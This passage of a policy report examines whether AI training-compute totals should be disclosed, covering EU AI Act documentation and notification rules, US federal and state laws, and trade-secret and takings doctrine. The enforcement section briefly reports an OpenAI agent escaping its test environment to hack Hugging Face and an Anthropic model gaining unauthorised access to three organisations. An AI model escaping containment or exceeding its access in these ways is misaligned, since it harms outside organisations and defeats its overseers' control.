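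He predicted that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings without copying it, because their own costs were falling at the usual rate. He also predicted in the same essay that American and Chinese labs would soon use any of DeepSeek's innovations they had not already found. Both predictions can be true, but the second implies that the published methods had some value to rivals.

Amodei also pointed out that anyone can verify the size of an open model, but not the number of tokens its developer used to train it. A company deciding whether to redirect its research based on such figures would have to trust its rival's account, unless a regulator or auditor had checked it.

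### What it takes to copy a method

A competitor that knows only that a better method exists still has to find it, and the cost of doing so depends on how much compute the experiments need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it uses the original paper to estimate the total compute used in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

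Developing the innovations often took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these nine were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model, though they sometimes needed many chips at once. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or with hardware no faster than eight H100 chips.

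This seems to support the case for secrecy. If a lab can test many ideas with little compute, learning that a tenfold saving exists might be enough to make it search until it finds one. However, Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced each innovation. He left out unreported failures and most of the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in large models. A competitor searching without a description would have to go through many of those failures itself, which it could mostly avoid if it had one.

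The compute used in experiments has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a meaningful amount. If that continues, the typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, nearly a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Barnett could not include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have taken more compute.

Even a full description of a rival's methods doesn't let a small lab catch up with a large one. Epoch AI doubts that labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying alone. A lab that copies a method still has to do a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do their own research, whatever they learn from rivals.

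Large companies can also copy small ones. If two labs both adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, the one with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold lead and gains ten times as much effective compute as the other. An unusually efficient small developer may therefore lose more by revealing its methods than a large one would. Yet the objection to publishing compute comes mainly from large companies such as OpenAI and Google.

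The most promising way for a smaller lab to catch up is to train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that this can reduce the compute a lab needs by several times. It doesn't take much data: DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to improve smaller models. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which may have yielded around 100 billion tokens. A lab can train this way without knowing how much compute was used to train the stronger model, as long as it has access to that model.

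### A measured case from the gas industry

Shale gas companies in the United States raised a similar objection. They extract gas by fracking, which involves pumping water, sand and a small amount of chemicals into rock. Many states feared pollution and required companies to publish the chemicals used in each well, and the companies complained that this would expose trade secrets. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) tested that claim in Pennsylvania.

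The state was useful to study because companies had to send their recipes to the regulator for more than a year before public disclosure became mandatory in April 2012. Competitors found these records extremely hard to get during that time, but the researchers later obtained them through public records requests and other means, so they could see what companies had done while their recipes were still effectively secret. Even after the change, a new well's recipe typically took 49 days to appear online. The researchers could therefore compare recipes that competitors could see with recipes from about the same time that were still hidden from them.

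The data covered 4,862 wells, which make 11.8 million possible pairs. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (identical fluids). Wells drilled by different companies had more similar fluids when the second company could have seen the first's recipe. This remained true after the researchers allowed for the date, the distance between the wells and the time between them.

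Companies that were good at copying also produced more gas. The researchers measured how closely each well's recipe resembled those of the most productive companies. When those recipes were visible, doubling this measure was associated with a 7.6% increase in gas per foot of well over the first six months. Resemblance to hidden recipes had no clear effect. For an otherwise average well drilled by the company Hunt in the northeast of the state, going from low to high resemblance raised predicted output by 29%.

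Companies also experimented less after disclosure became mandatory. The share of wells with unusual mixtures fell from 6.6% to 3.8%, and among the most productive companies, whose experiments others copied most, from 15% to 5.7%, according to NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019). This evidence is weaker than the evidence of copying because it compares only the periods before and after the law. Companies may have experimented less partly because the industry was settling on recipes that worked.

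The study gives AI developers a good argument for keeping training methods secret. It offers much less support for hiding compute totals, because the law made gas companies reveal recipes rather than an efficiency ratio. Competitors could already see how much gas each well produced, much as AI companies can see each other's test scores. A compute total is more like the volume of fluid pumped into a well. A competitor who knew both the volume and the output could tell that a rival was getting more gas from each gallon, but would still not know which chemicals to use.

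## What reporting rules require and who sees the figures

So far, none of the main laws in the European Union or the United States requires developers to publish their training compute. Pennsylvania, by contrast, first had gas companies report their fracking fluid recipes to a regulator and later made them disclose the recipes publicly. EU officials can demand the compute figure, and US federal officials were preparing a rule that might have let them do the same. State laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover.

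### The EU's documentation form

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation on each model. An annex to the Act lists training compute and energy use among the contents but doesn't specify how exact the figures must be, whereas the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* does. The form is part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign. It must still document its compute, but it can propose another way to show compliance, so it hasn't committed to the form's level of detail.

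The form sets different levels of detail for three groups. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can get the most exact figures. National authorities, which supervise AI products in each member country, get rougher ones. Downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model, get the least information.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
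|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
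| Compute used for a sample task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

If Meta filled in the form for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the AI Office could learn that the model had about 4.1 × 10¹¹ parameters and that Meta trained it on 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over roughly a million H100-days. A national authority would see a range of 100–500 billion parameters, about 2 × 10¹³ tokens and a compute figure of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company building a chatbot on the model would see only the parameter range.

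The form doesn't explain how to round to an order of magnitude. A figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ becomes 10²⁵ if the company drops the 3.8, but 10²⁶ if it rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. If an official doesn't know which method a company used, the true figure could lie anywhere in a range spanning much more than a factor of ten.

National authorities get training compute only to the nearest power of ten, but they can learn energy use to within about 5% because the rules provide no rougher energy figure for them. They could use the energy figure to narrow down the compute figure. A developer may write "N/A" for energy if its cloud provider won't supply the information needed for an estimate, but it should then say what is missing.

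Both kinds of authority can also ask how much compute the finished model uses on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Dividing that compute by twice the number of tokens gives roughly the number of active parameters. The only parameter count directly requested on the form is the total, which can be many times larger for a mixture-of-experts model.

The written answers may be more sensitive than any of these numbers. The form recommends about 400 words on the steps and techniques used in training, and another 200 on how and why the developer made its main design choices. Both the AI Office and national authorities can ask for these descriptions. If a regulator leaked them, a competitor might get an account of the developer's methods like the one DeepSeek published of its own, but much shorter.

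### Figures that officials have to ask for

Developers don't routinely send the completed form to anyone. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the part of the Code that contains the form, they must offer downstream providers the information meant for them, but they give officials the rest only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for strictly necessary items. National authorities must request information through the AI Office. They would typically do so when checking a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants, built on another company's model.

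Developers must keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. A company could therefore hold a precise compute figure for a decade without any official reading it. Officials who do receive the figure are legally required to keep it confidential and secure. The Code encourages signatories to consider making some of the documentation public but does not require it.

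Downstream providers can ask for more information than the form gives them if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits. Developers normally have 14 days to answer but can protect trade secrets. A downstream provider seems unlikely to need the training compute total for this purpose, since it can test the model directly.

A downstream company does need the figure in one case, when it modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company usually takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, so the original developer can keep its total private.

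Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. Apertus falls below the level at which the law presumes systemic risk, so its developers would probably not have to complete the form. The public loses little information in cases like this, because the compute is easy to calculate without the form.

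### The 10²³ and 10²⁵ thresholds

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. For example, the European Commission says a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold could count as general-purpose if it were unusually versatile. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

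One of the two published figures for SmolLM3-3B is above this threshold and the other is below it, apparently because they count operations differently. A small developer's choice of counting method could therefore determine whether its model appears to need documentation.

The higher threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, so the developer must test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notification should give the compute that triggered it to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the developer estimated it. This is the only compute figure that a developer must send to the EU without being asked.

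This can happen long before release. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two-week notification period starts then. If it is lower, the company must keep checking, because later training of the same model counts toward the total. An early notification would be much more useful to a competitor than a figure published with the finished model, since it would reveal that a large new model was in development.

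With the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows, a reported 2.4 × 10²⁵ could mean a true value from about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵, so the second significant figure suggests more accuracy than the rules require. The margin matters most near the threshold, where a company could estimate 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith but actually be using 1.1 × 10²⁵.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The developer must prove this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and pointing to its safety measures doesn't help. The Commission says developers should include actual or expected test results, such as forecasts based on scaling analyses. It also strongly advises them to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, and the training techniques.

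An official with both the compute total and the scaling analyses would know much of how the developer's model performance changes with compute. A company that wants to avoid the heavier duties may therefore have to reveal much more about its efficiency than one that accepts them. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so it is harder to argue that the largest models should be exempt from those duties, whatever their test scores.

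If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company. It can also classify a model below the threshold on other grounds. The guidelines explaining these rules show how the Commission intends to enforce them, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the Act.

### What the public can learn

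The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The list does not have to include compute figures, but competitors could usually infer that a listed model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The list is not a certain guide to which models exceeded that amount, because the Commission can add models for other reasons and remove those whose developers successfully contest the classification.

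For the best-known models, even a firm statement that compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP would add almost nothing. The two conflicting public estimates for GPT-4.5 are both well above the threshold, so the list couldn't help anyone choose between them. It would be more informative about models near the threshold, such as the 22 borderline cases Epoch AI found.

As of early December 2026, more than a year after the duty to notify began, there still seems to be no official list. In September 2026 the Commission declined even to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

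Developers must publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, they report the amount of text only in three broad ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 36 trillion would both fall in that range. A competitor that also knew the number of active parameters could use the range to calculate a lower limit on compute, but not a useful estimate of the total. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only cursory information about their data, or none.

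### Enforcement since August 2026

The documentation duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If a company ignores a first request for information, the Office can send a second and then fine the company for not answering.

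Mätzler, who represents AI developers in dealings with the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials had asked some of the most advanced developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention training compute.

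Those priorities reflected two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Compute totals would have explained little about either incident. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent its requests to the two companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

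It is therefore unclear how many compute figures the AI Office holds. It should have one for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP whose developer has notified it, and it may have asked for others. Some older models are exempt for now. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027. These include Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5.

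People outside the Office may eventually see some of the documentation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Outside evaluators may also examine particular models. The Act's confidentiality duties also cover people who help apply it, but each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, particularly if experts also work with developers.

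The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems and simplify compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, indicates that the amendments kept the 10²⁵ threshold, the two-week deadline, the public list and the documentation duties. The Commission can still change the threshold or set an official method for measuring compute without new legislation, although lawmakers can object.

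The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this makes it uncertain whether the duties apply to a model that its developer never intends to release. The notification rule can apply before training if a model is intended for the market, but the EU might never receive a compute figure for a purely internal one. This gap may matter more as companies keep stronger models for their own use.

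### The US federal rule that never took effect

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, to report to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets officials collect information from industry for national defence.

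Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model's parameters and how these were protected, and share the results of safety tests. The order did not specifically require them to report a model's total training compute, but it did require owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The reporting threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations.

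In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report information, including safety test results, to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

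The proposed rule did not specify how precisely companies had to report compute. A company's first notice could apparently have stated only that a run would exceed the threshold, although officials could have asked for the total in follow-up questions. Even without a number, the notice could have been sensitive because it covered planned runs, and a rival that learned of one would have known to expect a larger model.

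Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asked for confidential treatment, officials could not publish its information unless the president decided that withholding it would be contrary to the interests of national defence. A single file describing the future training runs of every leading American developer would also have been an obvious target for spies. The department recognised that storage was a problem and invited comments on how it should collect and keep the data.

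President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below the rule's threshold, while Grok-3 would have exceeded it if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but uses it to define which companies are frontier developers. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties. The law does not require either kind of developer to report its compute total.

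Companies have to include the compute from later training when they check whether a model passes the threshold, as the Huxiu commentary points out. The statute names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a developer that builds on an earlier model has to include the compute used for the original run. The developer therefore has to keep a running total but doesn't have to show it to anyone.

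Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering topics such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework explaining how they manage that risk. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company could mention compute in any of these documents, but it doesn't have to.

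SB 53 lets companies redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that included a compute figure could remove it from the published version on these grounds. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. They would rarely need this protection for compute, because the law doesn't require them to report it.

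The law may still reveal something indirectly. A company that describes a report as its SB 53 disclosure for a new frontier model implies that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is more informative than knowing a model passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, since fewer models exceed 10²⁶. But companies often publish similar reports for smaller models, so if a company doesn't say why it published a report, readers can't tell from the publication alone whether the model exceeded 10²⁶.

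New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have made it harder to avoid the law by training a small model on a large one's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version instead applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

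A developer covered by the New York law must publish its safety framework and report serious incidents, and may redact trade secrets. It must also register with the state, but the registration seems to cover the company's identity and ownership, not its training runs. As in California, the developer does not have to disclose its compute total unless an investigation requires it.

Illinois's SB 315 seems to use compute in much the same way. According to Huxiu, the law applies to developing models as well as deploying them, but its main disclosure duties still begin with deployment. It also requires annual audits by outside firms, which will start in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might have to see a company's compute records to confirm that the law covers it. Auditors often work for several companies in the same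 industry, so their duties of confidentiality could matter as much as a regulator's.

### Federal proposals

Federal law does not appear to impose a general duty to report training compute, and the main proposals differ in how directly they address it. The most direct was the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers must report to it and what they must publish. The information listed in the bill included the computing power used to train and run a model, but the agency could have decided how exact the figure should be and whether the public would see it. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

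In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order left the standard's contents to the commission. A standard modelled on California's would leave compute totals private. One that required technical documentation could bring American rules closer to the EU's.

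Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a more recent bill on 24 September 2026. It would first create a regulator, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, the same department that drafted the abandoned quarterly rule. Penalties would be up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### The regimes compared

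The table covers compute totals only. Most of these laws also require other information about a model or its risks.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who receives the compute figure | Precision | What the public learns about compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation | A general-purpose model on the EU market, usually above 10²³ FLOP | AI Office, on request | Two significant figures | Nothing |
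| EU documentation | Same | National authorities, through the AI Office | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| EU documentation | Same | Downstream providers get no figure | None | Nothing |
| EU notification | Reaching or expecting to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission, within two weeks | Two significant figures | A place on the public list, once there is one |
| US proposed rule (abandoned) | A current or planned run above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department, quarterly | Above the threshold; more only if asked | Nothing |
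| California SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Nobody routinely | None | At most, that a model passed the threshold |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | A frontier model and over $500 million in revenue | Nobody routinely | None | At most, that a model passed the threshold |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Possibly auditors | None apparent | At most, that a model passed the threshold |

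## Whether a compute figure is a legally protected trade secret

A training compute total can probably qualify as a trade secret for some closed models, but not for most open ones. Even if it qualifies, the developer usually still has to give it to a regulator with the legal power to ask for it. Officials who enforce the EU's AI Act must protect trade secrets, and California and New York let developers remove them from published documents.

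### What the US and EU tests require

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers all kinds of business and technical information, so a single number can qualify. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The number must also be valuable because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Reverse engineering a product and working something out independently are both proper means.

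The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) sets almost the same test. Information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The two laws differ slightly on what makes information valuable. The American definition concerns what other people could gain from the information. The preamble to the EU directive gives the broader example of information whose unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's financial interests or ability to compete. A company that had trained inefficiently might fear the reaction of investors, even if rivals could learn nothing useful from its compute total. Such a company would have a better argument in the EU than in the US.

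### Applying the tests to a compute total

Compute figures for most open models fail the secrecy requirement, because anyone can calculate them from published numbers. Figures for closed models usually meet it. For example, outsiders can hardly "readily ascertain" GPT-4.5's compute when two published estimates differ by a factor of about 60.

The large closed developers could probably show that they guard the figure. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over training data, states that all xAI employees sign confidentiality provisions covering every part of the development process, and that they can open only the datasets they need, for as long as a project lasts. OpenAI took a more specific precaution by rescaling the compute axis on its GPT-4 graphs. A developer can share the figure with a cloud provider or an investor without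 losing protection, as long as the recipient agrees to keep it confidential.

Value is the hardest part to prove. The developer would have to show that a competitor could gain something from the number itself, most plausibly the knowledge that a large saving is possible. The law requires little value, and potential value is enough, but a court would probably want more than the company's preference not to publish. Companies claim secrecy freely when they can do so easily, as drug makers have in Oregon. The state requires them to report costs and profits on some drugs, and by May 2020 they had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

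### A close estimate, a public hint and an unreleased model

xAI's Grok-3 is a model whose compute outsiders have estimated closely, using the company's own public remarks. xAI could reply that an estimate is not the number. But the exact number would add little to what rivals can already infer about efficiency. Suppose an exact compute figure lets a rival estimate efficiency to within a factor of 10. If the rival has only an outside estimate of compute, accurate to within a factor of 3, and the two errors are independent, its efficiency estimate is still good to within a factor of about 13. With an outside estimate accurate only to within a factor of 31, that becomes about 60. A trade secret claim is therefore weak for Grok-3 and much stronger for a model whose compute outsiders can only guess.

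Anthropic has publicly hinted at the training cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Publishing a vague version of a secret doesn't give up the precise one, so Anthropic could still claim the exact figure as a trade secret. The hint does make that claim harder, because the exact figure is worth less once the rough one is public. A company that announced both its chip-hours and its utilisation could no longer claim its compute figure as a secret.

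A company's trade secret claim is strongest for a model it hasn't released. Outsiders have no test scores, prices or response times to estimate compute from, and may not know the model exists. A rival couldn't yet judge efficiency from the figure, but could learn how large a model is coming and roughly when. Companies have long treated plans for unreleased products as trade secrets. Much of the figure's value to rivals disappears when the model is released, so a figure that qualifies for protection before release could be hard to defend afterward.

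### Why methods qualify more easily

LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, notes that trade secrecy is easier to claim for "nuts and bolts" information, such as manufacturing instructions or a recipe, than for general information. Competitors can copy a recipe directly. DeepSeek's technique for balancing work between experts would have been a clear case if the company had kept it private. So would the "one line equation" secrets Dario Amodei has described. A rival could infer from a compute total at most that such a technique may exist.

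The compute total can be more valuable, though, when combined with what is already public. If a developer has disclosed its token count but not its model's size, keeping the total secret would also protect the number of active parameters, which competitors could otherwise estimate and which may be worth more than the compute figure. In the Oregon litigation, the Ninth Circuit noted the reverse case, in which the secret is a compilation of data and a government that publishes only part of it may leave most of its value intact.

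### What protection means against a regulator

Trade secret law mainly restrains competitors, employees and thieves. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't prohibit otherwise lawful activity by federal or state governments, and the EU directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities or to the public. Drug makers argued that the federal act overrode Oregon's reporting law, but the trial court rejected the argument. A developer therefore can't refuse a valid request for its compute total just by calling the total a trade secret. Trade secret status matters more for what officials may do with the figure once they have it.

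In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The article covers confidential business information as well as trade secrets, so a developer doesn't have to prove that its compute total is a trade secret. Authorities must also have adequate cybersecurity to protect the data they collect, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

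One exception in the article covers cases where the directive itself excuses disclosure, such as journalism or public-interest whistleblowing about wrongdoing. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still provide information under criminal law. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that protect it adequately. These exceptions could let more officials see a compute figure, but they don't give competitors a right to see it.

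A competitor or journalist could still ask the Commission for the documents under the EU's general rules on public access. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires it. A request for one developer's exact FLOP total would probably fail, because the requester would have to explain why the public needs that specific number.

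### Freedom of information in the United States

Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that it got from someone else. For decades, most courts read "confidential" to mean that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Under that reading, the outcome of a dispute over a compute figure would have depended on how much rivals could learn from it.

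The Supreme Court dropped the requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps. Retailers objected that competitors could use the numbers to model their sales. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

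A compute total from OpenAI or Google would probably meet this standard, particularly under a law that promised confidentiality. IBM's figure for Granite 3.3 could hardly qualify, because IBM has published it. Harm is still relevant, because since 2016 a federal agency has had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects before it withholds a record. Courts have disagreed about what this requirement adds for business information, but it is much easier to meet than the requirement to prove substantial competitive harm.

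Exemption 4 applies only to federal agencies. A state that collected compute figures would follow its own public records law, and some of these laws let officials release a trade secret when the public interest requires it. Oregon's does, although when the Ninth Circuit ruled, the state had not published any of the information that drug makers claimed as trade secrets.

### When compelled publication takes property

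The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Monsanto made pesticides and had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data before it could sell them. Whether disclosure could be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

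- Before 1972 the law was silent about disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy in a heavily regulated industry, so there was no taking.
- From 1972 to 1978 the law let companies mark data as secret and barred the agency from disclosing it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After 1978 the law openly allowed disclosure of this data. Monsanto knew the terms and chose to sell anyway, so there was no taking.

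Even where disclosure could be a taking, the Court would not block it in advance, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) reached the opposite result. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's additives in descending order of weight, and its health department could publish the lists if this might reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this disclosure would be an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion rejected the idea that companies had given up the secrecy of their recipes in exchange for permission to sell a legal product.

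In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the western states, took a view closer to *Monsanto*. It weighed how far disclosure would upset reasonable expectations, how much value it would destroy, and what kind of government action it was. It concluded that drug makers can't complain of upset expectations if they sell in Oregon knowing that the state may publish their secrets. But the drug makers had challenged the law as a whole, so they had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking. The court accepted that many of the secrets might each be a single piece of data, and that publishing it might destroy the secret's whole value. An AI developer could make that argument about a FLOP total.

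Developers can also argue that language models had no long history of regulation in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Governments have regulated medicines for more than a century, and the court relied on that history when it judged what drug makers should expect. The Supreme Court may narrow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning anyway. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, has asked it to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, reports that in June the justices asked the federal government for its views.

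### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The closest AI example is California's AB 2013, which concerns training data rather than compute. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, their size (which developers can sometimes give as a range), and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. The law applies to models released since 2022.

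xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. Its claim about the size of its datasets is the nearest to a claim about compute. xAI says that competitors who knew how much data it used could work out what they lacked and fill the gaps. That seems a stretch for a bare total, which says nothing about what the data contains, and the same weakness would affect a FLOP figure.

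Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. He thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between products, and so faces only intermediate scrutiny.

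xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the company asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime. Since the March order decided only whether to suspend it, xAI could still win with better evidence.

Some of the reasoning would apply to a law requiring developers to publish training compute. A developer could easily avoid xAI's vagueness problem, because it would be defending one specific number, which it could show the judge in private. Proving that the number is valuable would be harder. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted data summaries, which weakens xAI's claim that complying means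 revealing secrets. Neither company has published compute totals for its leading models, so a developer fighting a compute law wouldn't face that objection.

Sokhansanj notes that a takings claim may also be stronger if the law is retroactive. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards, when it knew about the law. A compute law limited to future models would avoid most of this difficulty.

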